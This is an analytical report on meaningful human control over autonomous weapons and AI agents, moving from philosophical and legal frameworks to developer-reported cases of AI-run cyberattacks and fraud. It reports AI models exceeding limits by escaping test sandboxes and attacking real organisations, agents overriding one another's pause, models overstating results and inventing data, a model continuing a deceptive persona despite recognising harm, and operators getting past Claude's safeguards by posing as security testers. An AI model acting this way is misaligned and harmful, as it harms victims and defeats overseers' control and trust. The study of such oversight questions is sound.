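The most influential philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to avoid responsibility gaps, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to, because the phobia does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process by which a person acts, and derived two necessary conditions for control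 from this idea.

The tracking condition is that a system must respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and that people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. The system has to register the facts that matter and, when those facts change, behave as the relevant people's reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what the system would have done if things had been otherwise, so a good record does not prove tracking. They describe an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new pictures correctly. It was in fact detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

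Under the tracing condition, the outcome must always be traceable to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that someone in the chain must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. The Delft philosophers, as quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted ethics research, require "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person", however intelligent the system may be. Their model is the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink while knowing that driving would follow.

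A commander might send a weapon against a building on the understanding that it will not strike if children are inside. To satisfy tracking, the weapon must detect children when they are present, not report them when they are absent, and call off the strike if they are there. If the people inside are instead young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the weapon's behaviour should change too. A weapon that treated short people as children might do well in most trials but would still fail, as the wolf classifier did.

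Tracing requires different evidence about the same weapon. Someone must have known how it recognised a child and when it was likely to be wrong, and accepted its use on those terms. The outcome traces to the commander if the commander knew, or to the designers if they knew of a fault and kept quiet. If nobody understood the weapon, it fails the condition even when it spares every child.

The car example is a 2016 crash in which the system of a car driving in automated mode classified a large white truck as part of the sky, and the person in the driver's seat died. Tracking failed because the driver, the designers and the lawmakers all had the same reason to avoid the truck, and the car did not respond to it. Both conditions are necessary, so this failure alone means the car was not under meaningful human control at that moment.

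It is harder to say whether anyone satisfied the tracing condition, because the facts of the collision do not settle it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem in aviation. Pilots should find out beforehand whether their aircraft will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, or rely on others to check it for them. A pilot who neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision is responsible for the earlier neglect. If the pilot did everything properly but a designer or mechanic did not, responsibility moves to that person. For the car, an inquiry would need to establish whether the driver understood that the system could miss a pale truck, and whether the manufacturer had made that limit easy to discover.

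Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. The condition does not specify whose reasons count, and they could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's. Suppose a car is designed not to exceed the speed limit, even when its driver is rushing someone to hospital. It tracks the legislator's reasons but not the driver's, so two people given the same facts could disagree about whether it meets the condition.

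Work on AI agents has widened the disagreement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes proximal tracking, which concerns the reasons closest to an action, such as the instruction just given, from distal tracking, which concerns the broader aims behind it. An agent can follow the instruction exactly and still fail the aim. The same paper reports an argument that a system must respond to the reasons its user ought to have, not just the reasons the user actually has. The Delft philosophers, by contrast, allow that a system under full control may pursue bad goals. People who take different sides on that question will judge a case differently whenever the user's purpose is wrong. They have less room to disagree about tracing, because what a particular person knew and accepted is a matter of evidence, though they may still differ over how much understanding is enough.

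### From conditions to properties of civilian systems

Engineers cannot build a car to satisfy "the relevant moral reasons" unless they know what to put in the specification. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to make tracking usable for cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. They also compared tracking with the ideas of control that engineers and traffic psychologists already use.

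A larger Delft team went further. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties and illustrated them with automated vehicles and with AI that helps employers choose whom to hire:

- The system has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it may operate. A car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways and not outside schools.
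- The humans and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. A driver who thinks the car is steering, while the car expects the driver to steer, lacks this.
- The responsibility a person bears matches that person's ability and authority to control the system. It would be wrong to blame a driver who had half a second to take over.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

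Two judges would agree more often about these properties than about tracking, because much of the evidence is in design documents, interfaces and logs. They could still disagree about what counts as "suitable" or "matches". The property about ability and authority is probably the most helpful for judging a past event, because it concerns what a person could have done at the time and was entitled to do. The others are mainly instructions to a designer who wants to keep people in control, and somebody who sets up an AI agent for fraud has no particular reason to follow them. *Human-controllable AI* reviewed this civilian work and still described meaningful human control as closer to a philosophy of control than to a specific, actionable theory.

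### A graded model

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, gave up looking for one level of control that suits every weapon. They argue that humans must always fill three roles: they must prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, be in a position where criminal law can hold them responsible, and make the decisions about people's lives themselves, because a machine is not a moral agent. How much control these roles require depends on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works.

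Amoroso and Tamburrini use "if-then" rules to set what human control a weapon requires in given circumstances. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, a human must supervise it and be able to override its choices. The rules draw on five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Who does what | When the model allows it |
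|---|---|
| A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | By default |
| A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack | If states agree, for targets that humans chose during planning, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| A program selects and attacks targets while a human watches and can override it | If states agree, for purely defensive use against objects |
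| A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target reliably traces to a human |

A weapon needs the stricter control at the top of the table unless states have agreed an exception for it. Loitering, learning and operating in swarms are all reasons for more control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

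The strict default rests on an argument about what commanders can know. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, on which a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, the commander can give an order that would bring it about and without which it would not happen. They reply that commanders can claim this control only if they are confident that the real battlefield resembles their picture of it. Commanders can seldom be confident of this in a crowded and changing place. Machines also err in unexpected ways. For example, testers have got image-recognition systems to mistake school buses for ostriches.

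Two judges would probably agree more often under this model than under any of the others, at least about which level describes a case, because records usually show whether a person picked the target, approved it or only had the power to stop the attack. They might disagree about the Brimstone missile, which Article 36 had used to illustrate predictable technology. In one mode, an operator marks out a box and the missile finds a target inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link here because the missile selects what to hit. They call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. If a commander instead fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks, they regard the human as having chosen the targets, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The two accounts of Brimstone do not really contradict each other, since a commander may be able to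 foresee what a missile will do without having chosen what it hits.

The model's designers recognised a weakness in the levels, which record a person's formal role but not how well the person performs it. Someone who approves every proposal unread is at the same level as someone who studies each one. Supervision can also become a formality as machines get faster. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require the machine to provide understandable information and reasons for its proposals, and users to train to recognise its limits. Judging whether these requirements were met takes the same sort of discretion as judging whether people made what Horowitz and Scharre call "informed decisions".

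### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong word. In their view it implies micromanagement, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and is impossible when an enemy jams the radio link. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes borrowing from "mission command", the practice in many Western armies where a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result and leaves the method to subordinates. Subordinates are expected to show "disciplined initiative", or acting independently within the commander's intent.

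A fictional example shows how this would work with a robot. A commander orders an unmanned vehicle to take a wounded soldier to surgery by a partly hidden track, to put concealment before speed, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 or 3 per cent, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through, notes that the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the larger aim, and approves.

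*Meaningful Human Command* presents this as a success, and a good human subordinate might well have done the same. But the case is a poor basis for consistent verdicts. One judge could say that the vehicle was under command throughout, because it did what the commander wanted. Another could say that the 5 per cent limit existed to bring exactly this decision back to the commander, and that approval given after the detour had begun did not authorise it. The first view is probably more attractive because the soldier survived. If the soldier had died on the longer route, the same detour could look like disobedience.

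The analogy with a human subordinate is also incomplete. Armies depend on shared training, culture and mutual trust, and *Meaningful Human Command* concedes that mutual trust does not apply to machines. It relies on designers to shape the machine's constraints and preferences so that the machine decides within similar bounds to the commander's, and does not try to predict everything the machine will do. That gives up much of the predictability that Article 36 had asked for. The proposal would still help an investigator, because an order with explicit limits leaves evidence of which decisions the commander meant to keep.

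### When the agent interprets the order

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, starts from the same abilities and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper concerns the use of agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to merge battlefield data from many sources. If a commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one, the agent decides which cameras and sensors to consult, how to reconcile conflicting reports, when the evidence is good enough and whether to go back to a human at all. It also breaks the order into subgoals, rearranges them as circumstances change, and interprets new information in the light of what it remembers. Initiative and interpretation thus move from people to the machine, whereas older systems followed conditions that programmers had set in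 advance.

Davidovic proposes that any version of human control should, at a minimum, require human judgement to be a key part of the explanation for the outcome. It is not enough that the outcome would not have happened without a human.

Davidovic uses this requirement to answer three objections. The first is that people exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic answers that an agent which keeps revising its plan can take the outcome so far from anyone's intention that the intention no longer explains it. The second is that humans can oversee the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that the agent makes so many decisions so quickly that the overseers would need another AI system to follow them, and that system would be interpreting too. The third is that a human still decides whether to strike. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor who charges an innocent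 person because the police left a solid alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's omission explains the mistake.

The argument is about how such agents work, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using them this way. The prosecutor comparison shows that whoever filters the evidence can determine a decision, but not that they always do. A commander who can inspect the raw footage, or who has an independent source, is better placed than a prosecutor with only the police file. How much interpretation passes to the agent also depends on the order. "Photograph this bridge at noon" leaves it much less to interpret than "find the hostage". Davidovic recommends no longer treating a human signature as the main safeguard where it has no real effect, and putting more effort into testing and into limits that the agent cannot reinterpret.

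Two judges might disagree about what explains an outcome. Davidovic relies on ordinary language, meaning the factors people would mention first if asked why something happened, and admits that philosophers and lawyers dispute what an adequate explanation is. The answer also depends heavily on the question the judges ask. The commander's order explains why the army was looking at trucks, while the agent's analysis may explain why soldiers stopped the third one. Similarly, an operator's instruction may explain why hackers broke into a particular company, and the agent's choices may explain why they took the payroll records and left the design files.

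## What people and AI agents each did in recorded misuse operations

Most of what the public knows about AI-run crimes comes from the companies whose models the criminals used. Anthropic has published several detailed accounts, which identify each group by a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The misuse cases here are ordered by how much the operators left to the agent, from least to most. The order follows Anthropic's own assessments, which are not always consistent.

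### A data-extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes GTG-2002, a criminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells to programmers, to carry out the campaign.

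The operator gave the agent a file of instructions that applied to every session. It contained a cover story about authorised security testing, the operator's preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Targeting depended on which vulnerable systems the agent's scans found, rather than on a list of victims fixed in advance.

The agent also did most of the hands-on work inside the networks, and it made choices that a gang leader would normally make. According to Anthropic, it decided how to get in, which data to take and how to word the threats. It studied the victims' stolen financial records to set ransoms, which were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 but occasionally higher. It also drew up "profit plans" with options such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or extorting the individuals named in it. The operator presumably chose among these options, but Anthropic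 does not describe that choice.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role in this extortion case are hard to reconcile. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The August report describes the AI as making both tactical and strategic decisions, including about targeting. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contrasted the case with a newer one and said that humans in the earlier case had been "very much in the loop directing operations".

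Klein's remark is compatible with the November description, because an agent can carry out every step of an operation under somebody's direction. The claim about strategic decisions is harder to reconcile. The operator probably set the goals for each session and accepted many of the agent's proposals. The August report includes a simulated session summary in which the operator has switched off the agent's requests for confirmation and wants it to move on to the next victim when it finishes. The operator in that summary directs the agent only loosely, but a simulation is weak evidence of what the real operator typed.

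### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 entities, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Some press coverage confused the two numbers. CyberScoop, for example, reported in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

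People first built a framework, a piece of software that split an attack into small tasks, passed them to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the whole system and the part that took the most human labour. The operators also had to overcome Claude's training against harmful work, which they did by posing as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. After that, a person entered a target and clicked a button. The framework had several approval gates, which are points at which the agent waits for the operator's consent before going on. Anthropic describes this division of work:

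| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations |
| Surveying a target | Mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses, with several targets under way at once | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of the passwords, and access to particularly sensitive systems |
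| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take out and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Used the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

Sources differ on the number of human approval gates. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic put it at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in the company's diagram of the attack. People spent minutes reviewing work that had taken hours. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, a person approved the final selection only after the agent had created a lasting way back into the system and downloaded its results.

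There are other signs that people stayed involved. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein mentioned these hours as a clue to where the group was based, but they also suggest that the operation needed people present, since an agent can run at any hour. People also had to check the results. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented data. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

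Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. He told CyberScoop that the work still needed a human operator, which was why the company had called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

### What "80 to 90 per cent" counts

The most quoted finding about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the sources differ on what that figure measures. In the full report, Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent "of all tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In its web summary, Anthropic applied the 80 to 90 per cent figure to "the campaign". The headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) omits both the lower end of the range and the word "tactical".

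Tactical work means carrying out the steps of an intrusion, while total effort should also include building the framework, deceiving the model and planning the campaign. If building the framework took as much human labour as Klein described, people's share of the total may have been well above 20 per cent. Anthropic does not say whether it counted that labour.

Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. That is good evidence that a machine was doing the work, because nobody can type that fast. But a percentage needs a unit, such as hours, actions or decisions, and Anthropic did not publish one. People's share of the work varies greatly with the unit. It is between about 1 and 14 per cent of the time in the report's two worked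 examples, and almost none of the actions, since people gave only a few approvals among thousands of requests. Yet people made most of the decisions to move from one major stage to the next.

Most critics attacked the report's transparency or novelty and did not dispute the number. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, objected that it gave defenders no technical traces to look for and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant, Kostas T, who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", an accusation about motives that has no bearing on who did what. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher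 at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, made the criticism most relevant to the percentage. CyberScoop quotes her complaint that the public still did not know "how often humans had to intervene, or how reliable the outputs actually were". Outsiders need to know how often humans intervened to recalculate the human share, and how reliable the outputs were to judge how much of the AI's share was useful work. Time an agent spends on a made-up password still counts toward the AI's share.

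Even an exact figure for the agent's share of the work would not measure who controlled the operation. If a person makes 10 decisions and an agent takes 90 steps, the agent does 90 per cent of the work. A clumsier agent might need 990 steps to reach the same result, which would raise its share to 99 per cent even though the person made the same decisions. A commander who orders an air strike directs it without doing any of the flying. Someone can also do all the work without directing any of it, as a clerk does when typing entries according to a program's instructions.

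The percentage is more useful as a measure of labour. It helps explain how a small group could attack about 30 organisations, and it supports Klein's worry that operators can now "scale themselves fairly dramatically". An investigator would learn more about who directed the campaign from the table of stages.

### Standing workflows and a 34-hour theft

By 2026 some operators had stopped giving instructions for each task and were maintaining automated workflows instead. Anthropic describes one such group, GTG-20006, whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and military drone makers.

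The group used AI at every stage. In its campaign of deceptive emails, for example, workflows set up the websites and servers, sent the messages and monitored whether anyone fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' saved instructions. Another workflow rebuilt the group's hacking tools whenever security software detected them.

The group's members did more than maintenance. Anthropic's remark about revising instructions comes from its account of the email campaign. Elsewhere, Anthropic places the group in the middle of its range of autonomy, because a human made "each individual targeting decision" while Claude carried out the operations. But the group also had scheduled jobs that renewed its stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. A single label for the group would therefore hide large differences in human involvement between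 its activities.

The phrase "each individual targeting decision" also needs careful reading, because the operators did not choose everyone whose data they collected. They chose and broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then collected data from whichever guests connected. They used that data to choose particular people to focus on, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

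The agents had more freedom in the operations of GTG-50014. Anthropic suspects that this set of operators are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One operator broke into a company that supplies online software to other businesses and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The operator then copied more than 2,100 sets of credentials, covering over 40 corporate clients, in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", but this phrase, like the GTG-1002 percentage, does not specify what counts as work.

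These operators set a general goal, such as using a password or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent then examined the systems it found, wrote and ran its own programs, summarised the results and repeated the process until it had finished. According to Anthropic, the operator very often may not have understood each victim's systems and left the details to the AI. Such an operator knows what they want and who might pay for it, but not much about how the agent is getting it.

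Anthropic's general finding is that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. For the 34-hour theft, Anthropic reports that the operators used the first break-in to reach the supplier's customers, but it doesn't record whether a person selected those customers or the agents took whatever the supplier's systems contained.

Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, and notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human directed every step. Autonomy made operations faster, larger and cheaper to run.

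### Invented people on dating apps

Fraud can involve even less human attention to individual victims. In GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

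The studio decided how the deception would work. It instructed the model never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. The model wrote the messages, about 2.36 million of them in the two weeks, or nearly two every second. At that rate the studio's staff could hardly have read them before they went out. Other software faked likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

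The studio also hired people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. When these workers had to keep a conversation going, a different AI model offered three possible replies and the worker tapped one. A human sent each of those messages, but only chose from a machine's suggestions, within a scheme the studio had designed.

Only the studio could see the whole fraud. The model's instructions looked like ordinary role play, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning identified harm, including to users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but the model continued in character.

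### Test agents that chose outside targets

In the misuse cases, a person wanted somebody's data or money, even when the agent worked out how to get it. Two disclosures from 2026 describe agents that broke into real organisations when their developers had only meant to test them. These incidents were not agentic misuse, because the operations had no criminal purpose.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find and exploit flaws in software. The company meant to isolate the agents from the internet, and most of them from one another. In July, agents that were stuck on the test's problems got round those restrictions and looked for solutions elsewhere. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The German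 broadcaster DW reported that the models "went rogue". OpenAI says they were trying to cheat. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI's staff chose the test, ran it with reduced safeguards and started the agents. None of them chose Hugging Face as the target, and OpenAI called the result "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents took some direction from one another through a message board they had improvised inside a company system. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, in an exchange that resembled an approval gate with no person involved.

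After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that, as of 30 July, it had found three incidents in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets, set no limits on where they could look, and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

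In one incident, the testing partner had made up a company whose name matched a real web address. When Claude could not reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one. In another, Claude published malicious software to a public code library as part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company that the model had not known existed, and Claude then used credentials stolen from that company to go further. In the third, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. That model stopped when it concluded the target was real. The model in the first incident also recognised, in all four runs concerned, that it had reached a real system, but it carried on.

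Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That reasonably explains how the models reached the internet, but it explains less convincingly why one of them continued after identifying a real victim.

To judge misuse, investigators need separate evidence of who chose the target, because the incidents show that an agent's attack on a particular organisation doesn't prove that a person picked that organisation or even knew of it.

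### What a developer's logs can and cannot show

That evidence will often have to come from the AI developer's logs. They can contain the operator's instructions, any files saved for the agent to reuse, the agent's actions and replies, and the time of each. They can show that an operator named a company before the agent first scanned it, or that an agent ran all night without a new message. Sometimes they also reveal intent. According to Anthropic, the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

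The records are less reliable about who the operator was. Some hackers in Anthropic's cases used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared under the legitimate customer's name. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an investigator who treated it as one person would have attributed many people's decisions to a single operator.

Logs also cover only the part of an operation that passed through the developer's service, so a developer that finds no human decision in them can't conclude that nobody made one. Anthropic acknowledged that in the GTG-1002 campaign it could see only the use of Claude. The dating-app studio divided its work among several companies' models. The people behind a Kenyan influence campaign had settled their main political messages before they opened Claude. Once an influence operation's content is in circulation, Anthropic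 has to rely on other platforms and public reporting to track it.

A recorded approval also does not show what the person had read or understood. In GTG-1002, the operators' framework managed the move from one stage to the next, so an instruction to proceed could in principle have come from a person or a script. Klein's statement that a human reviewed the findings is some evidence, since his team had the full records, but outsiders have not seen them. The agent's own reports in the logs also need checking, because Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

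The evidence about the test incidents is better because the developers were also the operators. They knew what they had asked for, what they had meant to forbid and which targets they had chosen. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR. The published account of GTG-1002 had no comparable outside check.

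Complete logs help little if nobody reads them or if the readers don't understand them. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts in late July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

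## Setting the unit to be judged and finding who chose the targets

A judge applying the weapons criteria to an AI-run operation has to decide what to judge before asking who controlled it. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work was hard to interpret partly because it lacked a unit. A verdict on control is also hard to interpret if the judge never settles whether it covers a six-week campaign or one night's break-in. It is best to settle this before reading the logs, because someone who already has a view of the case can usually find a unit that supports it. The judge can then ask who chose the target.

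### Article 36's warning about the size of an attack

In war, the legal unit to be judged is the attack, although its boundaries are imprecise. In the 2016 background paper for Article 36, Moyes argued that the law cannot function unless an attack has some "spatial, temporal, or conceptual boundaries". Military planners distinguish between the tactical level (the local fight), the operational level (a campaign of many fights) and the strategic level (the war as a whole). Moyes wanted legal judgements about attacks to stay at the tactical level and feared that autonomy would move them to higher levels. A commander who can send a weapon to search for targets across a province for a week has an incentive to call the whole week one attack, because a single judgement at the start would then cover everything the weapon did that week.

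The person who gives that approval can weigh only the broad outcome. Suppose a general authorises a week of strikes on enemy armour and expects few civilian deaths overall. Even if the forecast is right, the operation may include a strike that no careful commander would have ordered, such as one on a vehicle parked beside a full clinic. Nobody decided to accept the risk to the clinic, because nobody looked at that vehicle. A single approval can therefore cover many acts that no human assessed.

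Moyes also thought the damage would build up, because it would weaken the reviews that states carry out before using new weapons. Some people regard those reviews as protection enough, but a reviewer has to know what an attack is to check whether a weapon can carry one out lawfully. If the development of long-running weapons has already loosened the meaning of "attack", those weapons will pass a weakened review.

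Lawyers also tie the judgement to the particular object attacked and not to the mission, even where they disagree about when it can be made. Aurel Sari describes one such dispute in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. The ICRC holds that each time a weapon selects and engages something, it carries out a separate attack that began when the user switched the weapon on. On this view, someone who releases a weapon that strikes 12 vehicles has launched 12 attacks, and had to be satisfied beforehand that each would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can do this, because there is no particular vehicle to assess when the weapon is switched on. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

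### Campaign, victim, intrusion or command

For a cyber operation, a judge could draw the boundary in four places. The widest is the campaign, which covers everything an operator does towards one goal over weeks or months. Investigators usually name and count cases this way, and the operator's purpose may be visible only at this level. For example, no single conversation on the fake dating apps revealed the fraud. But judging a whole campaign raises the same problem as judging the week-long attack over a province. If a judge treats 17 extortion victims as one unit, the criminal's one decision at the start looks like a decision about all 17.

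The unit could also be the victim, meaning one organisation or person and everything the operation does to them. The stakes differ between victims, since stolen patient records and stolen shop receipts do very different damage. A person can also realistically decide whom to attack, whereas few people could decide on every step. International humanitarian law requires attackers to aim at a specific military objective, and a particular victim is the closest counterpart to that. The main difficulty is that one victim often leads to others.

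An intrusion is one break-in, from first access until the intruder leaves or loses access. It comes closest to the Red Cross commentary's idea of an attack as a specific operation limited in time and place. Judging each intrusion separately also distinguishes a break-in in January from a return in June, when the operator may want something else. However, fraud and influence operations may involve no intrusion, and a single intrusion can expose hundreds of organisations.

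The smallest unit is the command, one instruction that the agent sends to a computer. Logs record commands exactly, so two judges would probably reach the same count. But GTG-1002's agents made several requests per second, too many for a person to decide on each one. If each command were judged separately, almost every AI-run operation would seem to have no human in control, even one in which the operator picked the victim, watched the screen and twice changed the plan. The law of war also uses a larger unit, the attack, which may include several strikes. Commands are more useful as evidence about a larger unit.

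The choice of unit can reverse the verdict. Suppose an operator gives an agent one instruction, and the agent breaks into 30 firms over two weeks. The table shows in how many units a person chose the target, for three wordings of that instruction.

| What the one instruction contains | Judged per campaign | Judged per victim |
|---|---|---|
| The names of all 30 firms | 1 of 1 | 30 of 30 |
| The names of 12 firms, and an order to find others like them | 1 of 1 | 12 of 30 |
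| A description of the kind of firm to attack | 1 of 1 | 0 of 30 |

A judge who counts campaigns would find that a person set the target every time, and would miss the difference between an operator who picked all 30 firms and one who could not name any of them. Counting instructions does not show who chose the targets either, because one instruction can contain 30 choices. Counting commands would understate the person's role. If each break-in takes 1,500 commands, the agent sends 45,000 in all, and even an operator who named every firm chose none of those commands.

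### What makes a group of targets specific

In the final week of their talks, delegates in Geneva argued about the difference between choosing targets and describing them. Paragraph 25 of their non-binding report contains the working definition of an autonomous weapon. Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon still meets the definition if people determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics beforehand, but not if they determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The exception was hard to apply because delegates could read "the tanks in the valley" as either a set of potential targets or a specific group.

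On 4 September, a few hours before adoption, the Chair stated an understanding for the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this understanding, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If a weapon instead works through a category "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage", it still counts as autonomous. No delegation challenged this at the time. Turkey, the only one to speak, said only that the characterisation was descriptive and left future understandings open.

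A commander who has watched eight tanks park beside a bridge and sends a weapon against them has chosen a specific group of targets, even though the weapon decides which tank to strike first. If the commander instead sends the same weapon to look for tanks along the river, the weapon chooses the targets, even if it destroys the same eight.

The distinction has support well beyond the campaigners, since the United States, which opposed several of the stricter control provisions, draws nearly the same line in its own policy. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the Defense Department's directive, under which a semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the talks, American officials made a separate case of using weapons whose operator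 "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets". They wanted to explore when a commander may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

Some delegations wanted a stricter version. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, in the debate of 31 August, Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each member. Panama and Colombia backed the same wording, which they credited to the ICRC and others. The Chair's explanation partly meets this concern because it requires people to determine the group themselves, but it does not clearly require them to know each member. The difference between determining a group and knowing each member is small for eight tanks beside a bridge but large for the customers of a software company.

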